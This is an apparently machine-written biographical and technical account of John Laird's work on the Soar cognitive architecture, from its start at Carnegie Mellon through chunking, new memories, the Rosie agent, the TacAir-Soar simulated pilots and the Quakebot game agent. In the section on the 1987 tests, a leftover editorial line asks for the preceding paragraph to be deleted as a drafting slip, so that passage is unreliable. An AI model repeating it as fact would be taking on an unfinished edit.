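# John Laird: a career building the Soar cognitive architecture

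## Training under Allen Newell and the making of Soar, to 1986

John E. Laird is an American computer scientist who has spent most of his career on one program, Soar. He began it in the early 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with his doctoral supervisor, Allen Newell, and a fellow student, Paul Rosenbloom. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a program that implements the fixed memories and processes of a mind and can take on knowledge of any task. In *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird describe an architecture as the frame within which thinking takes place. Unlike a chess program, Soar has no task built in. Its makers hypothesized that a few mechanisms, the same for every task, would suffice for general intelligence once the program had the right knowledge.

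Laird earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Michigan in 1975, then spent a year working at the computer maker Burroughs. According to the author biography on AbeBooks' *John E. Laird* page, the job was worthwhile but convinced him to go to graduate school. The University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2022) dates his Carnegie Mellon master's degree to 1978 and his doctorate to 1983. He joined the Intelligent Systems Laboratory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1984 and returned to Michigan as an assistant professor in 1986.

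Sources give different years for Laird's doctorate. Two podcast biographies, one for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning* series and one on the HumanCusp Blog, give 1985. *Soar: An Architecture for General Intelligence* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987), which set out the whole system, cites the thesis as 1984. The university gives 1983, which seems the safest of the three.

Rosenbloom was the Stanford member of the trio and taught there from 1984 to 1987, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2019). Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory issued its own copy of the joint paper, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom's *Soar* (1986), but the title page lists Laird under Michigan, with a note that he did the work at PARC. The Michigan retirement report also lists no Stanford post for Laird.

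### Newell's question

Newell (1927–1992) was one of the founders of artificial intelligence. With Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw he built the Logic Theorist, which in August 1956 produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem. In their survey of his research, *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) say he devoted his career to a single question: what is the nature of the mind? He distrusted theories that stopped at generalities and wanted each one backed by a working program, detailed enough to account for matters like how long people take to decide whether a number is in a list they have just seen.

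Newell also wanted one program for many tasks. The Logic Theorist could do only logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, separated its problem-solving machinery from the description of the problem, so that it could work on different puzzles. He spent the following decades looking for a better version of that machinery, and came to believe that a unified theory of the mind would have to be an architecture.

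Laird and Rosenbloom both joined one of these attempts in the late 1970s, the Instructable Production System. A production system is a program made of if-then rules that act when their conditions match the current contents of the program's memory. This one was meant to learn to schedule jobs in a workshop from instructions in English, so that nobody would have to program it. In his research memoir, *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) calls the goal premature by a number of decades and reports that Newell considered the project a classic failure. It did leave behind a good rule language, OPS5, and a list of unanswered questions about how a program should combine its existing knowledge with a search for missing knowledge.

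Soar began as a side project. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell wanted to build a teaching tool for the introductory AI course in 1981, partly as an excuse to learn the programming language Lisp. He ran out of time and recruited Laird to help. The tool was never seriously used in the course.

Meanwhile the two men were working on a more theoretical problem about weak methods, which are general search strategies that need little knowledge of the task. Hill climbing, for instance, takes whichever step improves the situation, and depth-first search follows one line of moves to its end before trying another. Researchers usually wrote each method as its own procedure and added some way of choosing among them. Newell and Laird hoped to replace both with a "universal weak method", a single scheme in which knowledge of the task would by itself produce the right kind of search.

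At first they avoided rules, which they feared would obscure the problem. They tried data-flow diagrams and Lisp, but neither worked, so they turned to Xaps2, a rule language Rosenbloom had developed. They named the result SOR, for "state, operator and result". An operator is a step the program can take, either internally or in the world, and applying one to a state gives a new state. SOR soon became SOAR, and later Soar.

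### Two theses and a merger

Laird's thesis dealt with what happens when the program's knowledge fails to settle a choice or carry out a step. Under his solution, universal subgoaling, the program itself sets up a subgoal to find what is missing, and can use its full problem-solving ability to pursue it. The programmer does not have to list the subgoals in advance. A subgoal can also run into trouble and produce subgoals of its own, so the program can reason about its own reasoning to any depth.

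Rosenbloom came at the mind from another side. Newell had asked him to help with a paper on practice. When people repeat a task, the time they take falls in a regular way, close to the formula

T = B × N^(−α)

where T is the time for one performance, N is the number of performances so far, and B and α are constants. With α at one half, say, it takes four times the practice to halve the time, which is why beginners improve quickly and experts hardly at all. Newell and Rosenbloom found the same shape across many tasks and suspected that something fixed in the mind produced it. Their candidate was chunking, an older idea from psychology in which several items in memory become one. They extended it from items to actions, so that a series of rule firings would turn into a single new rule.

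By Rosenbloom's account, the compression was easy, but getting a program to form the right new rules at the right moments, without being told when, was hard. He recalls at least a year of almost no progress, much of it spent pacing his office or walking in the park next to campus. The eventual solution was to tie learning to impasses, the points at which the program lacks the knowledge to go on. Whatever the program worked out to get past an impasse became a new rule.

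By 1983 there were two programs in Pittsburgh built on rules and impasses. One used them to learn, and the other, Laird's Soar, used them to solve problems. Laird had by then rebuilt Soar on OPS5 with automatic subgoals, and its impasses were much more general than the other program's. It was natural to merge the two. Rosenbloom writes that both men contributed ideas to the merger but Laird led the programming, since the implementation of Soar "was really his baby". Rosenbloom is recalling a friend's work after forty years, but his account fits the order of events in the 1992 survey. The credit probably can't be divided more precisely, because in that survey Laird and Rosenbloom list both chunking and universal subgoaling among Newell's scientific ideas.

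In the summer of 1983 Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell decided to make Soar the centre of their research. Rosenbloom, who had been about to accept an offer from Berkeley, stayed at Carnegie Mellon to work on it. Newell thought so highly of the project that he told Laird and Rosenbloom it was in the national interest for them to stay in Pittsburgh, but a year later Rosenbloom left for Stanford and Laird for PARC. The three continued to collaborate across their institutions. In 1986 they published a book, *Universal Subgoaling and Chunking*, which Rosenbloom described as his and Laird's theses "stapled" to a short joint conference paper.

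### How early Soar made a choice

Early Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as rules. A separate working memory held its current perceptual input, goals and conclusions. The program ran in cycles, each with two phases.

In the first phase, all rules that match working memory fire in parallel. Rules can only add information, which may trigger more rules, so the phase runs until no rule has anything new to add. Some of the additions are preferences, which mark a candidate operator as acceptable, rejected, better than another candidate, best, or no different from the rest. In the second phase, a fixed decision procedure with no knowledge of any task uses these preferences to pick an operator. It drops a rejected candidate even if another rule has marked it acceptable, and it uses only preferences that rules have added.

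Most rule systems of the time fired one rule at a time and needed some principle for picking it. Soar lets all the rules have their say and moves the choice up to the level of operators. When the preferences do not add up to a choice, that is an impasse, and there are four kinds:

- a tie, where several candidates remain and nothing separates them
- a conflict, where one rule prefers the first candidate and another rule prefers the second
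- a rejection, where every candidate is out
- no change, where nothing new comes up, typically because no rule can carry out the chosen operator.

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, sit side by side on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A rule proposes any move that puts a block onto the one it should finally rest on, so the candidates are A onto B and B onto C. A person sees at once that B must move first, because putting A on B covers a block that still has to move. Soar has no rule for this, so both moves are acceptable, there is no preference between them, and the decision procedure results in a tie.

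At this point Soar opens a substate (called a subgoal in the early papers), which is a workspace for reasoning about the missing knowledge. Soar comes with fifty-two general-purpose rules for such situations, and for a tie they propose evaluating each candidate in turn. The two evaluations are themselves operators, so they could also tie, and the ties would continue forever. To prevent this, another of these rules marks the evaluations as indifferent, and Soar picks one at random.

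Suppose Soar first picks A onto B to evaluate. No rule can score that move directly, so Soar hits a second impasse, called a no-change impasse, and opens a second substate beneath the first. There it tries the move on a copy of the situation. A rule about towers can now match, and it scores the move 0 because A rests on a block that has yet to move. Soar closes the lower substate and evaluates B onto C in the same way. That move scores 1 because C is already where it belongs. Another rule compares the scores and marks B onto C as the better move. This breaks the tie, so Soar closes the upper substate and moves B.

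Chunking happens as each substate closes. Soar starts from the result and works backwards through the rule firings that led to it, collecting the facts that were in working memory before the impasse arose. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Particular objects turn into variables. From the tie, Soar would learn something like this:

> Suppose x should end up on y, and y on z. If z is in its place but y is not, and the candidate moves are "x onto y" and "y onto z", then "y onto z" is better.

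The next time such a choice comes up, the new rule fires in the first phase and there is no tie to resolve. The rule will also fire for other blocks, because its conditions leave out the blocks' colour and whatever else was on the table, which the reasoning didn't depend on. Soar also learns from the inner substates, producing rules that score a move without trying it out.

Laird and colleagues knew that a chunk preserves the reasoning that produced it, including the mistakes. If the scoring rule is a poor guide to building towers, Soar will follow it faster after chunking. Their first version of chunking produced rules too narrow to be of much use, because it collected every fact that any rule had tested in the substate, including those from dead ends. They fixed this by working backwards from the result.

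The blocks example is also a case of the universal weak method. Soar looked one step ahead and took the move with the higher score, which is hill climbing, though nobody had given it a hill-climbing procedure. Without the scoring rule, Soar can recognise only the finished tower, and the same machinery searches depth-first. If it is told that an opponent makes every other move, it produces minimax, the standard search for two-player games. Laird and colleagues list some thirty methods that they obtained from various versions of Soar. They state eleven hypotheses about general intelligence and call only one unique to Soar, the hypothesis that such methods arise directly from knowledge of the task.

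### What the 1987 paper tested

By then Soar had run many textbook puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and missionaries and cannibals, as well as small demonstrations of parsing, concept learning and theorem proving. The claim that one learning mechanism served every task was based on closer studies of a few of these tasks.

One test of chunking used the eight puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty cell. Without chunking, Soar examined 20 states on the way to a solution. With chunking, it examined 15, so rules learned early in the attempt helped later in the same attempt. On a second run of the same problem, it examined 10, the length of the solution path. Laird and colleagues also trained Soar on a different starting position and goal, then gave it the original problem with further learning turned off. It examined 16 states,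 so the earlier training helped with a new problem, but less than practice on the problem itself.

John McDermott, a colleague who had moved to expert systems, teased the Soar group about working on puzzles, which prove little about real work. His R1 was one of the best-known expert systems in industry. The Digital Equipment Corporation used it to configure VAX and PDP-11 computers, deciding which parts an order needed and where each one should go. By about 1984 it had some 3,300 rules and a database of over 7,000 components. The Soar group responded by rebuilding part of R1 in Soar. The first version of R1-Soar covered about 16 percent of what R1 did, and a later one covered about 25 percent.

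They began by giving R1-Soar only the basic operations of the job, with no advice on which to prefer. Then they added a little advice by hand, in the form of extra rules, and ran each version with and without chunking. The figures for one small configuration task, counted in decisions, were these:

| Advice rules added by hand | No learning | While learning | After learning | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
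| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

In the top row, which is the famous one, Soar had no expertise in configuring computers and took 1,731 decisions, about 29 minutes on the machines of the day. It took 485 when it learned during the run, and 7 when it repeated the same task with every answer already stored. The 485 is more impressive than the 7 because Soar had to use what it learned before it finished the task. The second row shows the limits of this learning. Two rules from a person who understood the problem saved more decisions than everything Soar learned during its first attempt, and the learned rules were narrower than the hand-written ones.

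A harder test ran the extended version, which started with more expertise, on fifteen typical orders in sequence. This time Soar learned only from substates at the bottom of the hierarchy, where what it learned was most likely to apply again. On the first pass with learning on, decisions fell by 14 percent on average, nearly all from learning within a single order. Little carried over between orders, and some of what did was harmful, because over-general rules led Soar to make wrong choices that took time to recover from. After a second learning pass over the same orders, the total reduction was 84 percent, again largely because Soar remembered answers. Laird and colleagues partly blamed the rules they had supplied, many of which tested for a particular number when comparing two values would have been enough.

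That explanation points to what is arguably the real weakness of chunking, and their own results on the eight puzzle provide evidence of it.

*[Correction: please delete the paragraph just above, a drafting slip; the text continues from here.]*

How widely Soar could apply a learned rule depended heavily on how people described the task to it. Laird and colleagues showed this with the eight puzzle, using a set of 35 ready-made move sequences that together solve it from any starting position. Written out separately, the sequences would have taken 170 rules. When the board was described as a plain grid of numbers, Soar needed 112, because some of the rules it learned served several sequences. When the description instead stated which cells adjoin and where each tile belongs, Soar needed only 61. The learning mechanism was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the people who chose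 the description. Soar could not yet create new descriptions for itself.

Laird and colleagues also acknowledged that Soar could not plan deliberately the way other AI systems did, pick up a new task on its own, or recover once it had learned an over-general rule. They held that rules were the right form for all long-term knowledge and that chunking was the general way to learn. Laird later loosened these positions by adding other memories and another kind of learning. The most practical gap was that Soar did not yet have a working connection to an outside environment. Its eight puzzle existed only in working memory, and a person had typed in its initial knowledge of the puzzle as rules.

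## Running the Soar project at the University of Michigan, 1986 to 2022

Laird took Soar with him to the University of Michigan in 1986 and ran the project there for 36 years. He reports in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) that developers have used Soar to control more than twenty real robots. He and his students also gave it separate memories for facts and experiences, a way to learn from reward and a form of mental imagery.

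### Posts and honours

The University of Michigan promoted Laird to associate professor in 1992 and to full professor in 1998. He was associate chair of the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science from 2000 to 2004 and later held an endowed chair, as the John L. Tishman Professor of Engineering. Benefunder's *Using the computational structure of our mind to build general intelligent systems*, a fundraising profile, dates the chair to 2008. He retired from the active faculty on May 31, 2022, and became professor emeritus.

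He also directed the university's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory twice. The laboratory opened in 1988 with Laird among its first faculty members. The university's retirement report gives his first term as 1993 to 1999, but the laboratory's *Celebrating 30 Years of AI at Michigan* puts its start in 1992, when the first director, Ramesh Jain, left. Both give 2005 to 2006 for the second term.

His main honours are:

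- Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 1995. AAAI cited his work on machine learning, integrated architectures and unified theories of cognition.
- Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, lists him in a group of 41 due for induction on June 9, 2007.
- Fellow of the Cognitive Science Society. His name is on the Cognitive Science Society's *Society Fellows* list, which has no dates. Benefunder gives 2008.
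- Fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), 2011. Benefunder gives 2012, probably because the ceremony took place that February. The election was in the news by December 8, 2011, the date of the University of Michigan's *Thirteen U-M scientists and engineers named AAAS Fellows* (2011).
- The Herbert A. Simon Prize for Advances in Cognitive Systems, 2018, with Paul Rosenbloom.
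- The Stephen S. Attwood Award, 2020, the highest award of Michigan's College of Engineering, for teaching, research and service.

The Simon Prize comes with $10,000 from the Cognitive Systems Foundation. *Director for Cognitive Architecture Research at USC's Institute for Creative Technologies Honored* (2018), an announcement by Rosenbloom's employer, presents him as the winner and does not mention that he shared the prize. Rosenbloom lists it as one he won with Laird, and Michigan's retirement report records it for Laird's work on Soar.

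### How the project lasted

Much of the money came from the US military. *The Soar User's Manual* (Laird, Congdon and colleagues, 2023) credits two contracts, both involving the Advanced Research Projects Agency and a Navy organisation, with supporting its earlier versions. An Air Force grant supported Laird's work in 2022. The military's interest was practical as well as scientific, since Soar also controlled simulated pilots in training exercises.

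In 2003 and 2004 the same agency, by then called DARPA, paid for routine software work on Soar. In *Research in Architectural Approaches to the Integration of Empirical, Analytic, and Episodic Learning*, Laird (2005) describes a year of fixing bugs, rewriting documentation and improving the programming tools. He told the agency that earlier cognitive architectures had been either research software or proprietary. He wanted one that outsiders could download for free and actually use.

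The worst bugs appeared only in large systems that interacted with changing environments, which made them hard to reproduce. The team fixed the known crashes and released Soar 8.5 in November 2003, with a simple installer for Windows and Mac. Laird wrote the new introductory tutorial, which ran to more than forty pages. He reports that the three tutorial sessions at conferences and the Soar workshop drew 14 to 20 people each. Soar Technology, the company he had helped found, donated its own code for connecting Soar to other programs. Merging the two versions took much more work than the Michigan group expected, partly because they had misunderstood how much the company had finished.

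Laird assigned each part of the software to a particular person. Shelley Nason maintained the manual, Andrew Nuxoll maintained the editor for writing Soar programs, and Robert Marinier maintained the core code with Jonathon Voigt. Nason also worked on reinforcement learning, Nuxoll on episodic memory, and Marinier on emotion. Mazin Assanie, who worked on the debugger, later wrote his dissertation on a new version of chunking. This overlap between maintenance and research probably helped the project last. The people with new ideas about the architecture also knew the code everyone else was running, so a successful experiment had a good chance of ending up in a release.

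The University of Michigan's *Publications* list for Soar includes more than ten doctoral dissertations since 2010. Because Soar was free software, people elsewhere could use it too, and the list includes their papers on taking apart electronic waste and monitoring gas-turbine engines. In 2012 MIT Press published Laird's book, *The Soar Cognitive Architecture*. He had been working on a book about Soar since at least 2005, when he attached a draft first chapter to his DARPA report. In that chapter he complained that most AI researchers had given up on general human-level intelligence in favour of special-purpose algorithms.

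Users and developers met at an annual workshop. Ann Arbor hosted the 24th in June 2004 and the 45th on May 5, 2025. According to the programme of the University of Michigan's *45th Soar Workshop* (2025), several of Laird's former doctoral students were still presenting work three years after he retired. One of them, Peter Lindes, spoke about a Soar agent learning to make breakfast.

Outside this community, the field was moving away from Soar's approach. In 2015 the university's engineering magazine, *Michigan Engineer*, chose Laird to represent AI built from symbols, alongside a colleague who worked on hardware for neural networks. The magazine's follow-up, *Focused ambitions* (2023), reports that neural networks and machine learning had since grown enormously in funding and influence.

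### New memories and new ways to learn

Storing facts as rules proved awkward. Rosenbloom recalls that the group found a method, data chunking, that needed no new mechanisms, but that Soar eventually replaced it with separate memories. Keeping every fact in working memory was also impractical, because Soar compares its rules with working memory, and the comparison gets much slower as working memory grows.

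**Semantic memory** holds facts outside working memory until the agent retrieves them. Yongjia Wang and Laird described a first version in 2006, and Nate Derbinsky later worked on making it efficient for large stores. To retrieve a fact, the agent creates a partial description, such as "a room with a trash can", and Soar returns the full description of the best match.

If several facts fit, Soar favours those that the agent has used often or recently, and those linked to what is now in working memory. An agent that has been reasoning about a river will tend to retrieve the river sense of "bank" instead of the financial one. This scheme comes from ACT-R, the other long-running cognitive architecture, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. Facts enter the memory only when the agent deliberately stores them or a developer loads them from an existing database.

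Jule Schatz tested the scheme against human behaviour with the Remote Associates Test. Each problem gives three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them, here "cheese". Laird reports that the best of several Soar models accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how difficult people found the problems, which is a striking fit, though on only one narrow task.

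**Episodic memory**, which Nuxoll developed with Laird, records what has happened to the agent. Soar automatically takes a snapshot of the main contents of working memory at the end of every decision. An agent can then describe part of a situation, retrieve the closest match and step forwards or backwards from there. For example, a robot sent to fetch an object can recall where it last saw it. To save space, Soar stores only the changes between snapshots. Retrieving a recent episode always takes about the same time, but retrieving an old one gets slower as the record grows. Justin Li used episodic memory to study how an agent might remember to do something later.

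**Reinforcement learning** lets an agent improve its choices from rewards. Early Soar picked at random among operators that its rules marked as indifferent. Nason and Laird added rules that attach a number to such an operator, an estimate of the total reward it will lead to. After each step, Soar adjusts the estimate. In one of the two standard methods it supports, called SARSA, the adjustment is

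Q ← Q + α × (r + γ × Q′ − Q)

where Q is the estimate for the operator just used, r is the reward received and Q′ is the estimate for the next operator chosen. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose a robot values moving forward at 4. It moves and receives no reward, but its next operator, grasping the object, has a value of 10. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the value of moving forward rises to 4 + 0.1 × (0 + 9 − 4) = 4.5. Over many attempts, the value of reaching the object spreads back to the moves that lead there.

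Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences don't settle the choice. A developer can write a rule that rejects any move into a wall, and the robot will follow it from the first trial while learning by experience which of the remaining moves is quickest. Reinforcement learning is harder to combine with chunking, which relies on the same reasoning always giving the same result, because a choice that depends on numeric preferences may come out differently next time. In 2022 Soar still did not form chunks from such choices.

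**Mental imagery** lets Soar agents use spatial and visual details that symbols leave out. A symbolic description can state that a box is to the left of a ball, but it is poorly suited to working out whether a turning truck will scrape the box. Scott Lathrop and Samuel Wintermute worked with Laird on a spatial-visual system that keeps images or three-dimensional models of the scene. The system, which handles only vision, lets agents retrieve particular facts about the scene or add imaginary objects and move them. For example, an agent can move an imagined vehicle along a path to see whether it hits anything before moving the real one.

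**Emotion-based reward** was the least settled of the additions. A Soar agent normally gets its rewards from hand-written rules, such as one that rewards picking up an object. Marinier, Laird and Richard Lewis tried to generate reward inside the agent, drawing on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise when people judge a situation in relation to their goals. The university's retirement report lists "emotion-inspired processing" among Laird's extensions of Soar, but Laird writes that this kind of reward existed only in an experimental version.

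Laird uses a small puzzle to show how several of these parts work together. A person imagines the word "WOW" turned upside down, then says when they last saw the sister of the person the new word names. An agent built by James Boggs uses imagery to turn the word into "MOM", semantic memory to find out who the mother's sister is, and episodic memory to recall the last meeting with her, with rules managing each step.

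Chunking also changed. In his 2022 dissertation, Assanie described a new version he had designed to address the over-general rules that were a problem in early Soar. The goal was to make each rule as general as the reasoning behind it allows and no more.

### Teaching Rosie

From 2011 the group combined many of these mechanisms in Rosie, an agent that learns new tasks from a person's instructions while doing them. Laird and others call this interactive task learning. Scott Huffman built a predecessor, Instructo-Soar, in the early 1990s, and the idea goes back to Newell's failed Instructable Production System of the 1970s. Rosie has controlled a tabletop robot arm, several mobile robots and simulated robots.

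In a simplified example, a person tells the robot to store a cup in a cupboard. Rosie has words for the objects but no task called "store", so no rule can carry out the instruction and Soar reaches an impasse. The person explains that the goal is for the cup to be in the cupboard with the door closed, then gives the steps: open the cupboard, pick up the cup, put it inside and close the door. Rosie already has operators for these steps and carries them out. It keeps a description of the task in semantic memory and a record of what happened in episodic memory.

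Rosie can then go back over the episode and work out why each step helped. Chunking turns that reasoning into rules, with variables in place of the particular cup and cupboard:

> If the task is to store x in y, and y is closed, propose opening y.

The next time the situation matches, the rule fires immediately, so the person does not have to repeat the instruction. The rule also applies to a plate and a drawer. Laird credits Shiwali Mohan's 2015 dissertation with this combination of episodic memory, reasoning about past behaviour and chunking, which can produce a new rule from one example.

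James Kirk extended the approach to games and puzzles, and Rosie learned more than sixty, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. It had to learn the goal, the legal moves and any special terms, such as what "captured" means in a given game. Aaron Mininger worked on tasks that combine goals with fixed procedures, such as patrolling a simulated building and raising the alarm if there is a fire. A demonstration of Rosie won an AAAI award, and according to the University of Michigan's *John Laird* news page, Rosie could carry out a new task alone after a single training session.

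That speed depends on the knowledge Rosie's developers give it before the first lesson, which includes language, basic actions and how to learn from a teacher. Rosie understands only a restricted form of English. Laird says it also makes little further progress without close human guidance, because it can't form new abstract concepts or invent new abstract operators by itself. Rosie removes much of the need to program each task, but a person still has to break the task down into ideas that Rosie already has.

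### Laird's evaluation of Soar in 2022

In the year he retired, Laird rated Soar on capabilities that he considered important for an agent with humanlike intelligence. He took the first nine from a list Newell had published in 1990 and added others. A "yes" meant that Soar agents had the capability to a significant extent, and a "partial" that some agents had shown aspects of it but that it was not commonly available. A "no" meant that no Soar agent had shown it. The result was eight yeses, five partials and two noes. (Laird writes of 16 items, but he skipped one of Newell's numbers, so there are 15.)

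| Rating | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Yes | flexible behaviour; goal-directed behaviour; acting in real time; coping with complex environments; reasoning with symbols; reasoning with images and space; using many kinds of knowledge; reasoning about the past and future |
| Partial | language; learning from experience; acting independently within a social community; reasoning about its own reasoning; emotion |
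| No | a sense of self; core and commonsense knowledge |

Newell had rated Soar on his own items in 1990, and Laird's ratings mostly matched his. Laird raised language and social life from "no" to "partial". Learning had first made Soar famous, and Laird had spent decades adding to it, but he lowered its rating from "yes" to "partial" because developers had to design each agent with learning in mind. Soar also still lacked ways to pick up facts automatically, form general categories from perception, or learn to predict what would happen next.

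Laird wrote that an optimist would take the total to mean Soar was well past halfway, but that after forty years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". He offered two explanations.

One concern was that the ratings were too generous. Researchers show a capability in several tasks and then treat it as if it would work in any task. A Soar agent that can plan, for example, may not be able to plan with whatever knowledge a new situation requires. Laird thought many of the items would deserve only a "partial" by a harsher standard. This objection to his own count is serious because most of the yeses depend on agents that people built for particular purposes.

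The other explanation, which he felt most strongly about, was that Soar could not "bootstrap" itself. He wanted an agent to start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across many tasks. Soar agents did well on specific tasks, and Rosie could learn new ones, but only with a teacher. Laird was unsure whether the agents lacked common sense because nobody had given them the knowledge or because Soar's memories and learning mechanisms could not have handled it. He saw some progress in a project by Steven Jones, in which an agent used its memories of past events to learn what its actions do, and then used that knowledge to plan.

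## Simulated pilots, game characters and Soar Technology

The simulated military pilots of the 1990s were TacAir-Soar, for aeroplanes, and RWA-Soar, for helicopters. Laird wrote in 2022 that they were still the largest Soar systems anyone had built, and that TacAir-Soar had more than 8,000 rules. People wrote the programs' knowledge, so the programs never had to build it up themselves. They brought Soar into use outside the laboratory and led to the founding of a company, Soar Technology.

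### TacAir-Soar

Pilots who train in simulators need other aircraft in the sky. These were usually "semi-automated forces", simulated vehicles that relied on someone higher up for any decision requiring judgement. DARPA's Synthetic Theater of War programme aimed to simulate whole campaigns with thousands of units, so it needed simulated pilots that could decide for themselves. It funded work that began in 1992 at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Randolph Jones wrote the first version of TacAir-Soar.

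Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that by the end of the decade the program could fly most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Each simulated pilot starts with mission orders, keeps track of the situation around its aircraft and coordinates with other pilots, human or simulated. Nobody steers it, so to change what it does, people have to send new orders over a simulated radio or data link, as they would with a real pilot.

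Flying a mission is too big an operator to carry out in one step, so Soar opens a substate and chooses smaller operators within it, continuing down to individual manoeuvres. Meanwhile the rules keep matching against the current situation. In simplified form, a rule for a bomber pilot might be:

> If you are on the way to a target, an enemy fighter is attacking, and no escort has engaged it, propose fighting it.

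If Soar selects that operator, the bomber leaves its route. Once the fighter is gone, the rule no longer matches and the pilot can go back to the strike. A fixed script would need a separate branch for every point where a fighter might appear.

People wrote these rules from military doctrine and interviews with experts. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that the developers linked the rules to these sources so that others could check the pilots' behaviour against them. Chunking probably contributed little or nothing. Laird later left it switched off in a game character built with the same techniques, because the character did so little internal reasoning that there was hardly anything to turn into new rules. TacAir-Soar therefore tested Soar's decision process at scale and how much knowledge a team could write by hand.

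Early versions fought human experts only in restricted simulations of air combat, as *Intelligent Agents for Interactive Simulation Environments* (Tambe, Johnson and colleagues, 1995) describes. The big test was a 1997 training exercise that the Synthetic Theater of War programme ran for 48 hours without a break. TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in it. The exercise showed that autonomous pilots could populate a full-scale simulated campaign in real time. The following summer, the Air Force looked at whether they worked well alongside human pilots.

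### Flying with people

RoadRunner '98 was a five-day exercise in July 1998, centred on the Air Force Research Laboratory in Mesa, Arizona. Crews in linked simulators flew twice a day. The laboratory had only four crewed F-16 simulators, so TacAir-Soar supplied more aircraft to fill out the formations. It flew over 200 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). This was the first time these simulated pilots had flown as friendly forces close to human pilots.

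Their main jobs were to attack air defences and bomb enemy airfields while other aircraft escorted them. For the first two days the bombers shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did, which meant that the escorts were failing and the bombers were too busy defending themselves to reach their targets. By the third day the trainees had drawn level, and by the end of the week the bombers almost always got through. The trainees clearly improved, although flying two missions a day would probably have helped them whoever they flew with.

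The government also wanted simulated forces that nobody could tell from people. As evidence, Nielsen and colleagues describe a human pilot who lost his flight leader, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft and followed it for some distance before a controller corrected him. A single incident is weak evidence, and the pilot was judging little more than how the other aircraft flew. The laboratory's detailed graphics also revealed jerky corrections in flight that more casual observers had missed. Nielsen worked for Soar Technology, which had an interest in the results, but his paper openly reports faults like this one.

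A demonstration later that year, COYOTE '98, added speech. Commercial software turned a person's spoken orders into text for TacAir-Soar and turned the program's replies into speech. The simulated pilots understood only a limited vocabulary, but this mattered less because military pilots already use standard short phrases. After five minutes of practice with the vocabulary, a new human pilot could lead a simulated wingman into combat.

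During the exercise, one pilot used the wrong phrases and his simulated wingman drifted out of sight. When he ordered it to turn to heading 270, it kept flying straight and replied, "Roger, authenticate XYZ". The theatre's rules required pilots to check unfamiliar orders with a code, and someone had programmed that rule into TacAir-Soar.

### Why Laird turned to games

Laird reused the simulated pilots' design in computer games. He and Michael van Lent presented an early version of the work to game developers in 1999. *Intelligent Agents in Computer Games*, by van Lent, Laird and colleagues, described it to AI researchers the same year.

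Laird's goal was to give game characters human-level intelligence, and he thought games were a good place to work towards it. A chess program can see the whole board and search through possible replies, but a player in a shooting game sees only part of the world, has to act while events continue, and faces opponents who adapt. The player can also move, turn, jump or shoot at any moment, which makes exhaustive search infeasible. A character that copes with all this has to combine perception, memory, planning and quick reactions, so researchers have to work on these abilities together.

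Games also had a practical advantage over robots, since the game software could supply what a character saw and heard. But in Quake II, the game Laird used most prominently, a wall was a collection of polygons, so his agent had to measure distances and build its own map. To keep the mapping simple, his group limited the agent to flat levels with rectangular rooms and corridors.

The agent, called the Soar Quakebot, played "deathmatches", in which players collect weapons and health and try to kill one another. Its senses were roughly those of a human player, so it could see unobstructed objects in front of it and hear nearby sounds. The game updated its senses ten times a second, and Soar made 30 to 50 decisions a second, so it could reason through several steps between updates. The basic version had 715 rules and 100 operators. It chose weapons, chased enemies by sound, retreated when its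 health was low and hid in corners, but it did no planning. Improving it meant writing more and more specialised tactics.

Game developers who saw it kept asking whether it could anticipate a human player's actions. Laird's 2001 paper *It Knows What You're Going To Do* describes how he added this ability.

### Predicting an opponent

The Quakebot predicts an enemy's moves by working out what it would do in the enemy's place. Suppose it sees an enemy far off, facing away and heading north towards a room with a health pack. The prediction then goes as follows:

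1. The Quakebot selects an operator for predicting the enemy, and Soar opens a substate.
2. In the substate, it builds a rough copy of the enemy's situation from the enemy's position, health, armour and weapon. It assumes that the enemy knows the same map.
3. The Quakebot's own tactical rules match this copy and propose getting the health pack. A few extra rules simulate the journey, so it doesn't have to work through every turn and step.
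4. With the health pack gone, the rules propose wandering off. The far room has only one exit, so the simulated enemy comes back down the corridor to where the Quakebot is standing.
5. The Quakebot compares distances, counted in rooms. The enemy needs four moves to return and the Quakebot is already there, so it waits beside the door and shoots the enemy from the side or back.

This is close to what Soar did with the blocks in the 1980s, when it tried a move on a copy of the table before making it, except that the game continues while the Quakebot predicts. If the enemy turns round halfway through the prediction, the rules withdraw the operator and the Quakebot deals with the attack. The Quakebot also stops predicting if the simulated enemy reaches a point with several equally good options. Laird decided against following every branch because the real enemy would have moved on by the time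 the search finished.

The prediction took 34 new rules and small changes to three old ones, which is not much for a new ability in an agent of this size. The Quakebot needed so few because it already had the tactics and only had to apply them to someone else's situation. None of the new rules referred to a particular level of the game.

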